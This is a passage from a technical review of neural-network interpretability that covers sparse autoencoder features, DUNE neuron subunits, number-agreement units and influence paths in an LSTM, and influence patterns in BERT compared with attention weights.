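An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. In the pentagon example, a feature of strength 1 comes back exactly, but a feature of strength 0.5 comes back as 0.28, because subtracting 0.31 removes most of it. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, each comes back as 1.45. When researchers trace a circuit through SAE features, these errors add a term that carries part of the computation but that nobody can interpret.

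In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in DINOv2, another vision model. They replaced one layer's activations with each method's reconstruction, then recorded the share of variance it preserved and the resulting image classification accuracy. Their coherence score measures how similar the images that activate a unit most strongly are to each other in the model's own representation.

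| Units | Coherence | Variance preserved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Principal components | 33.0 | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |

The most accurate SAE was less coherent than the original units, and the most coherent SAEs lost 10% to 15% of the variance. A panel of three AI models compared 12 kinds of unit and ranked the original units ninth, ahead of two SAEs and a transcoder. Whether learned features are easier to read than the original units therefore depends on the method, and the more readable features leave out more of what the network computes.

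Another problem is that the features may not be the natural ones. Arora and colleagues name two ways this can happen. In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead. The penalty on total activation can directly cause absorption. Suppose a network stores "plural" and "scissors" along perpendicular directions. With a feature for each, the word "scissors" activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. One feature that combines both directions needs a total activation of only 1.41. The SAE's "plural" feature would then fire on most plural nouns but not on "scissors", and anyone who relied on it to find plurals would miss some without knowing why.

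The same arithmetic made an SAE seem useful for the neurons that hold *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. The SAE's sparsity penalty doesn't distinguish a direction that the network uses as one feature from a combination of two features that often occur together.

SAEs also differ from one training run to the next. Bağcı and colleagues trained each type of SAE three times on the same data with different random starting weights. Even for the most stable type, the archetypal SAE, the directions were on average only 87% similar across runs. A feature can therefore reflect the random starting weights as well as the network. Neurons don't vary in this way, because they are parts of the network itself.

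Features, like neurons, can also change meaning as their activation increases. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature at increasing activation levels. At low levels, the images mostly showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court. At high levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball. A label based on the strongest activations would cover only the ball.

### Weaknesses of neurons

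Neurons reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, but many of them have mixed or unexpected meanings. The neurons that Arora and colleagues assigned to "say Austin" include one described as relating to words ending in "un", and one of the two for Dallas responds mainly to Houston. These labels make sense for a question about Dallas, but would mislead anyone who found the same neurons active in a different text.

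Size is the other difficulty, even when each neuron has a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are far more connections than neurons. When they selected connections as well, they needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 candidate neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness on agreement. They call for ways to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions. Grouping neurons is a way of combining them, so the two approaches differ less when the aim is an explanation that a person can read.

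This also helps to reconcile the evidence on each side. Colin and colleagues found that people recognise learned directions more easily than neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that reproducing a behaviour takes as few neurons as learned directions. Both can be true of the same network. The studies also used different kinds of network. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent design changes, such as the gated MLP blocks in Llama, may have made neurons sparser, in which case results from AlexNet or ResNet50 may not apply to newer networks.

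### Splitting a neuron into subunits

DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues introduced, keeps the exactness of neurons and tries to separate their meanings. It assumes that when a unit responds to two unrelated things, different inputs from the previous layer are responsible. If unit *u* reads the previous layer's activations *q*ⱼ with weights *W*ⱼ, then input *j* contributes

*c*ⱼ = *W*ⱼ × *q*ⱼ.

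The method has four steps:

1. Find the image regions that activate the unit most strongly.
2. List the contributions *c*ⱼ for each region, scale each list to the same length, and sort the lists into clusters. The clustering method decides how many clusters there are.
3. Create one subunit for each cluster. If input *j* contributes mainly to one cluster, give its whole weight to that subunit. If it contributes mainly to a few clusters, divide the weight among those. Otherwise, divide it equally among all the subunits.
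4. Add up the subunits to recover the original unit.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for fur, 3 for polished wood and 1 for brightness, and responds to both dogs and violins. A dog picture has input activations of 4, 0 and 1, so the inputs contribute 8, 0 and 1. A violin picture has input activations of 0, 3 and 1, so they contribute 0, 9 and 1. DUNE would create one subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and another with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. For the dog picture, the subunits' responses are 8.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 9. For the violin picture, they are 0.5 and 9.5, which add up to the original 10.

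In DINOv2, the subunits had a coherence score of 64.9, higher than any SAE's, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The panel of AI models ranked them second among the 12 kinds of unit. They also had the best score when a single concept had to predict a unit's activation over the whole set of images, including weak activations. Three runs on the same data produced subunits that were 92% similar on average. In an image-captioning model, suppressing the subunits for an object such as a cake removed it from the caption and damaged the rest of the caption less than suppressing the original units or SAE features did.

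The perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the split is right, because any way of dividing the weights, even a random one, would add up to the original unit. The case for DUNE therefore rests on the coherence scores and the captions. The original units may also be a weak baseline. The units in this layer are 768 values calculated from 3,072 inputs, which is the shape of an MLP block's outputs, not of its hidden neurons. If they are outputs, they are the kind of unit that Arora and colleagues found to be a poor basis in Llama, and hidden neurons might have scored better than 36.2.

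DUNE also solves only part of the problem of distributed representations, because it separates concepts that share a unit but doesn't group the units that encode the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different neurons may encode the same concept. Most subunits are also active to some degree on most inputs, often negatively. The method currently works only on certain kinds of layer. Each unit in a circuit of subunits could be easier to interpret, but the circuit could contain more units than the original.

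### Training models with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the model itself easier to interpret by keeping most of its weights at zero during training. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer has thousands of incoming and outgoing weights, so its connections are hard to follow. In the sparse model, each neuron has only a few. Arora and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sparsity in a model's design is valuable for interpretability. The drawback is that this approach requires training a new model, and a readable circuit in that model doesn't explain how an existing model works.

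Critics object that such circuits may also be unfaithful to the model they come from. Researchers isolate a circuit by searching for a small set of units and connections that can perform a task while the rest are held at fixed values. If the search selects only for good performance and small size, it can find a set that performs the task differently from the complete model.

In the agreement task, for example, a model might have one route that finds the subject and another that copies the number of the nearest noun. Suppose the complete model follows the subject whenever the two routes give different verbs. On sentences without attractors, both routes give the right verb, and the nearest-noun route may need fewer connections. The search could then return the nearest-noun route, with a faithfulness close to 1 and connections simple enough to draw by hand, and a reader would misunderstand how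 the model chooses the verb.

A completeness test can expose the mistake, because the model would still choose the right verb after researchers removed the nearest-noun route. A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" can also expose it, because the isolated circuit would choose "is" and the complete model would choose "are". Sparse weights make a circuit easier to read, but researchers still have to run these checks, as they would with a circuit of neurons or SAE features in an ordinary model.

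## How does influence travel through the units of a recurrent network?

A circuit lists the units that a behaviour depends on, and a path also gives the order in which they act. For example, changing the subject's number changes one unit, which changes the next, until the change reaches the score for the verb. In a recurrent network, a path also has to specify the word at which each unit acts, because the network reuses the same units at every word and a unit can affect its own later values.

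The best-studied case is number agreement in a single two-layer LSTM, which Gulordava and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia and released in 2018. Transformers have since largely replaced recurrent networks in large language models, as *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) notes, so this work is mostly of historical interest. State-space models such as Mamba still have recurrent memory, however, because they update a state at every token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which combines Mamba layers with attention.

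### Why a memory cell can hold a value

At word *t*, each layer of an LSTM receives an input **x**ₜ, which is the word's embedding or the output of the layer below, and its own previous output **h**ₜ₋₁. It then calculates six lists of numbers:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | **f**ₜ = σ(**W**₁**x**ₜ + **V**₁**h**ₜ₋₁ + **b**₁) |
| Input gate | **i**ₜ = σ(**W**₂**x**ₜ + **V**₂**h**ₜ₋₁ + **b**₂) |
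| Output gate | **o**ₜ = σ(**W**₃**x**ₜ + **V**₃**h**ₜ₋₁ + **b**₃) |
| Candidate value | **g**ₜ = tanh(**W**₄**x**ₜ + **V**₄**h**ₜ₋₁ + **b**₄) |
| Memory cell | **c**ₜ = **f**ₜ**c**ₜ₋₁ + **i**ₜ**g**ₜ |
| Output | **h**ₜ = **o**ₜ tanh(**c**ₜ) |

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. Training sets the matrices **W** and **V** and the constants **b**. The last two rows multiply each cell separately, so no cell mixes directly with its neighbours. The score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of the second layer's outputs plus a constant.

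If we hold the gates fixed, the derivative of a cell's value with respect to its value one word earlier is just the forget gate, *f*ₜ. Over several words, the derivative is the product of the forget gates:

| Forget gate at every word | Share left after 5 words | Timescale in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 99.5 |

*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) defines the timescale as −1/ln *f*, which is the number of words it takes for a value to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

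The input gate also has to stay nearly shut, or later words will overwrite the value. Suppose a cell stores −1 for the singular subject in "The boy near the cars". For each of the three words after "boy", the forget gate is 0.98 and the input gate is 0.02. If "near" and "the" have candidate values of 0, the cell goes from −1 to −0.98 and then −0.96. If "cars" has a candidate value of +1, the cell becomes 0.98 × (−0.96) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.92. The plural noun has moved the value slightly toward plural, but the cell still indicates a singular subject.

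Influence can also travel through the output **h** into the next word's gates and candidate values. Each step along this route multiplies the influence by a learned weight and by the slope of σ or tanh, among other factors, and the slope of σ is at most 0.25. In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) split the training signal into the part that travels straight along the memory cells and the part that takes these other routes. When the weights are large, the second part can overwhelm the first. They randomly blocked some of the second part while training a network to reproduce symbols after a delay of 100 steps. When tested with a delay of 200 steps, the network reached 91% accuracy, compared with 65% after ordinary training. This suggests that the direct route carries much of the long-range information.

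Most cells in the Gulordava model hold values only briefly. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) gave the model the same passage after different beginnings and measured how quickly each second-layer unit's activations converged. The difference halved in under three words for about 70% of the 635 units they could measure, and took more than seven words to halve for only about 13%.

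### Decoders trained on the network's states

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained decoders to predict the verb's number from the model's states, one each for the forget gates, input gates, output gates, memory cells and outputs of each layer. On sentences where the model chose the right verb, the decoder for the second layer's memory cells averaged 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for the first layer's. On sentences the model got wrong, these accuracies fell to 65% and 58% respectively.

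They also trained decoders at one word and tested them at others. A decoder trained on the memory cells at the subject worked poorly at later words, but decoders trained at the words between subject and verb also worked at the other words in between. The model therefore seems to store number in one form at the subject and in a more stable form afterwards.

To test whether the model uses this information, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it after the subject and slightly changed its memory cells and outputs to move the decoder's prediction towards the correct number. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences (from 32 to 35 correct out of 41) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar (from 261 to 279 out of 369). The first increase is less impressive than the percentages suggest because the sample was so small. The intervention also supplied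 the correct number. The experiment shows that later steps respond to the direction the decoder found, but it does not show which units matter.

### Two number units

Lakretz and colleagues located number in individual units by setting each of the model's 1,300 units to zero in turn, as described earlier. Only units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the difficult sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%:

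| Beginning of sentence | Intact | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |

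Removing unit 988 affected only singular subjects, and removing unit 776 affected only plural ones, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the singular unit and the plural unit. On the sentences Linzen and colleagues had collected from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

Much as in the worked example above, the singular unit's forget gate clears the old value at a singular subject, and its input gate lets in a new one. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit, number 1150, whose activation rises across the whole stretch from subject to verb and drops immediately afterwards. Its connections to the number units are exceptionally strong. While it is active, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so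 they keep their stored values.

This control by other units may explain why Chien and colleagues measured a timescale of only about three words for the two number units, compared with about seven for unit 1150. Their shared passages began after a comma followed by "and", where a new clause often introduces a new subject that the number units would have to store.

Removing either number unit had little effect on accuracy when the verb came straight after the subject, because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units, which encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. The code for number is therefore highly local over long distances and more distributed over short ones.

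Ablating units one at a time also missed some units that can change the verb. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) trained a search to find a small group of units, and a value for each, that would reverse the model's choice of verb without changing its other predictions much. Holding an average of 3.3 units at these values throughout the sentence reversed the choice in 99.3% of cases. Over 25 runs, the search chose unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44% of runs. It also chose units 79 and 498 every time, and both are in the first layer by Lakretz and colleagues' numbering.

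Other models also have sparse number units. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing the two most influential units reduced average accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. In seven of the models, the most influential unit encoded both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Readable recurrent units also occur outside language. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban stores its planned moves in particular channels, each assigned to one direction.

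### From total influence to paths

Ablation identifies units that matter but does not trace how the subject's number reaches them or how it gets from them to the verb. Lu and colleagues traced this route in the same LSTM, on the same sentences, in five steps:

1. **Choose an output.** They use the agreement score *q* (correct verb minus wrong verb).
2. **Construct a number-neutral subject.** For "boys", this is the point halfway between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys". It isn't the embedding of any real word, but it should keep the meaning the two forms share and remove the difference in number.
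3. **Measure the total influence.** They apply integrated gradients along the line from the neutral subject to the real one. The result adds up to *q*(real subject) − *q*(neutral subject).
4. **Split the total over paths.** By the chain rule, the derivative of *q* with respect to the subject is a sum with one term for each path. Each term is the product of the derivatives between neighbouring steps on that path, averaged over the line in step 3.
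5. **Refine the leading path.** The first division treats each gate, candidate, cell and output of a layer as one step containing 650 numbers. Lu and colleagues then split the leading path into strands that each pass through a single neuron.

The number of paths grows quickly with the number of words between the subject and the verb. Within one word, influence can cross a layer through the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate value or the output gate. Two layers therefore give 4 × 4 = 16 paths when the verb follows the subject directly. Each further word lets influence move on from either layer's cells or outputs, so one word between them gives 152 paths and two give 1,089. "The boys near the car" has three words after the subject, which gives 6,946 paths, and adding "kindly" raises the total to 41,561.

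Influence is easier to split by neuron over the steps where the second layer stores the grammatical number. Each cell directly affects only itself at the next word, so there are only 650 paths through these steps, one per cell. Splitting every step by neuron would produce far too many paths to calculate.

The choice of a neutral subject affects what the method measures. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, divided the same model's verb scores into contributions from the words and from the constants **b** in the gates and candidate values. The constants alone favoured the singular verb in nearly every sentence, whatever the subject. The network therefore defaults to the singular and depends on the subject mainly to choose a plural verb. A subject halfway between the two embeddings might still leave the model preferring a singular verb. Influence paths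 account only for the difference the real subject makes to this starting point, so they leave out any preference already present there.

### Two paths worked by hand

Consider a network with one memory cell that reads two words. The subject's number is *x*, which is 0 for the neutral subject and 1 for a plural one. The cell stores it at the first word, so *c*₁ = *x*. At the second word, the input gate is shut and the forget gate depends slightly on the first word:

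*f* = 0.8 + 0.1*x*, *c*₂ = *f* × *c*₁, *q* = 2*c*₂.

For the neutral subject, *q* is 0. For the plural subject, *f* is 0.9 and *q* is 1.8, so the total influence is 1.8. It travels along two paths:

- On the memory path, *x* changes *c*₁, which changes *c*₂ directly. The derivatives are 1, *f* and 2, and their product is 2*f* = 1.6 + 0.2*x*. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the average is 1.7.
- On the gate path, *x* changes *f*, which changes *c*₂. The derivatives are 0.1, *c*₁ and 2, and their product is 0.2*x*. The average is 0.1.

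The two influences add up to the expected total of 1.8, with 94% passing through the memory path and 6% through the gate path. The memory path's influence would be zero if the forget gate *f* were zero, so a path can depend on a unit that its influence does not pass through.

### The leading path in the LSTM

In every type of sentence that Lu and colleagues tested, the same path had the most positive influence on average. The subject's grammatical number enters the first layer's candidate values, then that layer's memory cells and output. At the same word, it passes into the second layer's candidate values and memory cells. It stays in those cells until the model predicts the verb, when it passes through the second layer's output to the agreement score.

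| Beginning of sentence | Paths | Leading path's share, singular subject | Leading path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy / The boys | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| … near the car | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| … near the car kindly | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The share is the path's fraction of all *positive* influence. Lu and colleagues also calculated the probability that the leading path had more influence than another randomly chosen path in a random sentence. It was 1.0 for singular subjects but 0.91 to 0.93 for plural ones, so with plural subjects the path ranks first on average but not in every sentence.

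Of the 650 neurons on the path, units 776 and 988 consistently had the most influence. Lakretz and colleagues had found the same two by ablation, so two different methods identify them as the most important units in this layer.

Lu and colleagues found that each unit had high influence with both singular and plural subjects, but ablating it hurt performance with only one of them. The difference could come from the baseline, which is zero for ablation and a neutral subject for influence. Suppose the plural unit's activation is −1 for plural subjects, 0 for singular ones and −0.5 for the neutral subject. Zero ablation then changes the activation only when the subject is plural. Compared with the neutral subject, however, a plural subject lowers the activation by 0.5 and a singular one raises it by 0.5, so the unit helps to signal both.

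Lu and colleagues also conclude that these are the only neurons important for agreement when the verb directly follows the subject. Their evidence does not support this, because they examined individual neurons only on the leading path, which carried less than half of the positive influence in those sentences. The ten short-range units that Lakretz and colleagues removed also matter for agreement in such sentences.

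The influence of a noun between the subject and the verb travels through the same sequence of steps, starting at that noun's position. It usually favours the verb form that matches the noun's own number, which is the wrong form when the subject's number differs. In sentences like "The boys near the car", the second noun's influence favoured the wrong verb form 94% of the time. The subject's leading path carried the same share of influence whether or not the two nouns matched in number.

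Lu and colleagues therefore attribute errors to a distracting noun outweighing the subject, not to the network losing the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues found that the number units almost always indicated the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units caused the errors. Both explanations could hold, because a distracting noun could shift the number units slightly, as "cars" did in the worked example, and completely change the short-range units. But Giulianelli and colleagues found that decoders were already less accurate at the subject in sentences the model later got wrong, so some errors may start before the distracting noun appears.

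### Does one path account for the behaviour?

Lu and colleagues tested the leading path by replacing other parts of the network with their average values over all the test sentences. The table shows the share of correct verbs, averaged over singular and plural subjects with matching and opposite nouns, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Parts allowed to vary with the sentence | "… near the car" | "… near the car kindly" |
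|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Only the subject's leading path | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Only the other noun's leading path | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Both of these paths | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| All except the subject's candidate values | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| All except the other noun's candidate values | 0.93 | 0.99 |

They conclude that the leading paths account for most of the network's handling of the subject's number, but the results support a weaker claim. The full model is 0.37 above chance on the first type of sentence and 0.46 on the second. The subject's path alone is 0.20 and 0.19 above chance, or about half and two fifths of the full model's advantage.

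The drop to 0.51 and 0.55 shows that the candidate values at the subject are essential, but it does not show that the network depends entirely on this path. Replacing the subject's candidate values in both layers blocks every path that passes through either set of values. For "The boys near the car", that is 2,152 of the 6,946 paths, so the other 2,151 blocked paths may be responsible for part of the loss.

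Keeping only the leading path is a fairer test of that path, but it may underestimate the path because the averages that replace the rest of the network can favour one verb form. In the sentences with "kindly", the subject's path alone gave an accuracy of 0.56 to 0.60 for singular subjects and 0.79 to 0.83 for plural ones, which suggests a constant bias towards plural verbs. A path could carry the subject's number well and still fail to overcome this bias.

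The averages can also help the path, because all the sentences in a test have the same structure and the second layer's forget gates need to hold the subject's number over the same words. The gates' average values therefore already contain the right timing. In ordinary text, the network has to control when it stores and releases a number, and unit 1150 appears to be part of how it does this. The leading path follows each second-layer cell to the same cell at the next word, so it leaves out the connections from unit 1150 to the number units' gates. To explain how the network handles agreement, we need both the path and the units that control its gates.

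### What a small share means

The leading path's share of 0.03 is large given the number of paths. If the influence were spread evenly over all 41,561 paths, each would have a share of 0.000024, so the leading path has more than 1,000 times an even share. In the shortest sentences, the leading path's share of 0.33 is only about five times an even share. From the shortest sentences to the longer ones, the number of paths grows by a factor of about 2,600, while the leading path's share falls by a factor of 11. Influence is therefore more concentrated in the longer sentences, relative to the number of possible paths.

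The share also depends on how finely we divide the network. If we split the leading path into 650 strands that all push towards the same verb, each strand has a smaller share than the whole path, although the network hasn't changed. If some strands push towards the other verb, a single strand can have a larger share than the whole path, as when strands of +9 and −8 add up to a path of +1. This makes it hard to compare shares from networks with different designs or from different levels of detail.

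Paths that cancel each other can make the share smaller still. Suppose three paths have influences of +1, +9 and −9. The first path's influence equals the total, 1, but its share of the positive influence is only 0.1. The two large paths can cancel if, for instance, they pass through two units with opposite effects on the verb. Cancellation may help explain how a path with 5% to 10% of the positive influence can recover about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

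Thousands of smaller paths can together have more influence than the leading path, even when it is far larger than any other single path. The leading path is the network's main single route for number, and we can use it to decide which cells to examine. To say that it explains the behaviour, we need tests like those above, in which it has so far accounted for about half of the behaviour.

An incomplete account of a mechanism can still make useful predictions. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues reasoned that if only a few units can carry grammatical number over a distance, a network should have trouble storing the numbers of two subjects at once. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", it must store the number of "son" until the outer verb, "avoids", and the number of "girl" until the inner verb, "loves". They predicted that it would fail on the inner verb because the number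 units would still be storing the number of "son". The Italian LSTM did fail there, and its errors were so systematic that its accuracy fell below chance. People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but their accuracy stayed above chance.

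## How do pathway explanations of attention models compare with those of recurrent networks?

In the LSTM, at most a few tens of thousands of paths lead from a subject to the verb, so researchers could calculate the influence of every one. A transformer has far too many paths for this, so *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies a different method to agreement and other tasks. BERT is an early transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In the agreement task, the hidden word is the verb, as in "the author that the guard likes ___ young". The output is again the agreement score.

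### Why nobody can list the paths

The BERT model tested on agreement has six layers with eight attention heads each. For a ten-token sentence, the model has one vector at each position after each layer, and any position can affect any other in the next layer. A path to the verb's final vector can start at any of the ten tokens and pass through any position after each of the first five layers, which gives 10⁶ paths.

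This count ignores how influence crosses a layer. Influence can pass through any of the eight attention heads or, if it stays at the same position, through the skip connection, which adds the position's old vector to the heads' output. Each vector can therefore receive influence in 8 × 10 + 1 = 81 ways, and six layers give 81⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹ paths. These counts agree with Lu and colleagues' figures of at least a million paths between word vectors and a hundred billion once attention heads are included.

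The number of paths depends mainly on sentence length in an LSTM and on the number of layers in a transformer. In the LSTM's longer sentences, each extra word multiplied the number of paths by about six. In a transformer, each extra layer multiplies it by 81 in this example. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a ten-token sentence has 121¹² paths, or about 10²⁵.

### Influence patterns and the search for them

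An influence pattern is a list of nodes that influence passes through in a given order. Neighbours on the list don't have to be directly connected, so a pattern includes every path that visits its nodes in that order. If *s* is the subject's embedding and *t* is the agreement score, the pattern [*s*, *t*] includes all paths between them, and [*s*, *a*, *t*] includes only those that pass through node *a*.

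The influence of a pattern is the sum of the influences of its paths. The chain rule makes it possible to calculate this sum without listing them:

influence of [*s*, *a*, *t*] = average of (∂*t*/∂*a* × ∂*a*/∂*s*).

The derivative ∂*a*/∂*s* already adds up all the routes from *s* to *a*. As in integrated gradients, the average covers a series of steps from a baseline embedding to the real one.

The search, which Lu and colleagues call guided pattern refinement, starts with [*s*, *t*] and adds one node at a time. It tries every node in the next layer and keeps the one that leaves the pattern with the most influence. Consider a small network with nodes *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ in one layer and *b*₁ and *b*₂ in the next. Its six paths have these influences:

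| | Through *b*₁ | Through *b*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *a*₁ | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Through *a*₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Through *a*₃ | 4 | 2 | 6 |

1. The pattern [*s*, *t*] has an influence of 11. The search compares the three totals and adds *a*₃, which leaves an influence of 6.
2. It compares the two paths through *a*₃ and adds *b*₁, which leaves an influence of 4.

The search returned a single path, [*s*, *a*₃, *b*₁, *t*], but it is not the strongest one. The path through *a*₁ and *b*₁ has an influence of 5, but the search rejected *a*₁ because its other path has an influence of −3, which lowered the total for *a*₁.

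In BERT, the search first picks a position after each layer, then picks a head or the skip connection for each step. If a word favours the wrong verb, the search looks for the pattern that most strongly favours that verb. In a ten-token sentence, each word has about 28 billion head-level paths, but the search needs only about a hundred calculations per word.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the strongest path. They compared each of 100 patterns with 1,000 random alternatives, and the head-level patterns were stronger than all of their alternatives. These patterns are therefore unusually strong, but they may not be the strongest. If one path in a million were stronger, a word would have about 28,000 stronger paths, and 100,000 random comparisons would probably miss them all.

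### Results for BERT

Lu and colleagues measured concentration, the share of a word's influence that its pattern carries. They also tested whether the patterns are enough to perform the task. For each sentence, they kept the nodes in the patterns of all the words that favoured the right answer and set the other nodes to zero. The table gives the concentration for these favourable words and the resulting accuracy:

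| Task | Word-level concentration | Word-level accuracy | Head-level concentration | Head-level accuracy | Intact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, "that the guard likes" | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Agreement, "that likes the guard" | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Agreement, "the mechanic said the author" | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agreement, "next to the guard" | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
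| "himself" or "themselves" | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| "himself" or "herself" | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The word-level patterns preserved almost all of the accuracy on agreement, while the same number of random nodes gave an accuracy of only 0.55 to 0.60. However, a word-level pattern keeps every head and skip connection between its chosen positions. A pattern that moves between positions once includes 9⁵ × 8, or 472,392, head-level paths.

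Narrowing the pattern to a single head-level path kept more than half of the pattern's influence on agreement but brought accuracy much closer to chance. The strongest path can therefore carry much of the influence without being enough for the task. Zeroing so many nodes puts the model in an unnatural state, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Some accuracies in the test were higher than the intact model's. On the choice between "himself" and "herself", accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.99. The experimenters had used the right answer to decide which words favoured it, and had dropped the patterns of the words that counted against it. The test can therefore remove distractions that are present in the intact model. It shows that the patterns carry enough information for a correct answer, but overstates how well they reproduce the model's own behaviour.

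Across all the tasks, skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes the search chose between neighbouring layers. In a six-layer model, that is about four and a half skip connections and one and a half attention heads per path. In one example, the grammatical number of the subject "farmers" stays at the subject's position through most of the network, and then attention head 5 in the last layer moves it to the verb's position.

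Lu and colleagues tested whether heads could replace the skip connections in the patterns by substituting all eight heads of the layer for each one. Accuracy on agreement was only 0.50 to 0.58, although the network now had more nodes, which shows that the skip connections are necessary. They don't bypass the whole layer, however, because the path still passes through the MLP block that follows. This method doesn't divide that block into neurons, so it wouldn't identify small sets of neurons like the 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama.

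The patterns also revealed possible mistakes that can't be detected from accuracy alone. In an example with a singular subject, "that" influenced the verb through the same route as the subject, as if it were a singular pronoun. In an example with a plural subject, its influence first passed through a different head to the subject's position, which would fit a word that marks the start of a clause. The model may therefore sometimes choose a singular verb for the wrong grammatical reason. Lu and colleagues present these as observations about particular sentences that need more quantitative evidence.

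### Why attention weights are misleading

An attention head's weights are easy to read because they are positive and add up to 1 at each position. They show how much the head takes from each position, but not what it takes or how this affects the output. For example, a head might give "the" a weight of 0.9 and "farmers" a weight of 0.1. If the information from "the" would add 0.1 to the agreement score at full weight, and that from "farmers" would add 5, then "farmers" contributes 0.5, more than five times the 0.09 from "the".

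The weights also can't show whether a word favours the right or wrong verb, because they are never negative. A subject and an attractor could have the same weight and opposite effects. The weights don't measure the information that passes through the skip connection either.

Another problem is that a position can hold information from other words as well as its own. After the first layer, the vector at "guard" may also contain information about "farmers", so a later head that attends to "guard" could be retrieving the subject's number. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2021) used gradients to trace each head's output back to the original words. Because of this mixing, the results differed significantly from the attention weights, though the weights still gave useful information about what a head does locally.

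Lu and colleagues also built patterns by following the largest attention weights. Keeping only those patterns gave an accuracy of 0.49 to 0.63 on the agreement tasks, compared with at least 0.96 for their own word-level patterns. The weights are still related to influence. In 57% to 59% of cases on these tasks, the head on the influence pattern had the largest weight for that step, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

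### The LSTM and BERT side by side

| | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network stores number | Memory cells in the second layer, mainly two over long distances | The whole vector at the subject's position |
| How number reaches the verb | The same cells hold it until the verb | Skip connections carry it up the layers, and attention moves it to the verb's position |
| Number of competing paths | 16 to 41,561 from the subject | About 10⁶ (word level) or 10¹¹ (head level) from all words |
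| Concentration of influence | 0.03 to 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.33 (word level), 0.16 to 0.21 (head level) |
| Accuracy after ablating the rest | About 0.70, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 intact | 0.96 to 1.00 (word level) or 0.56 to 0.70 (head level), compared with 0.96 to 1.00 intact |

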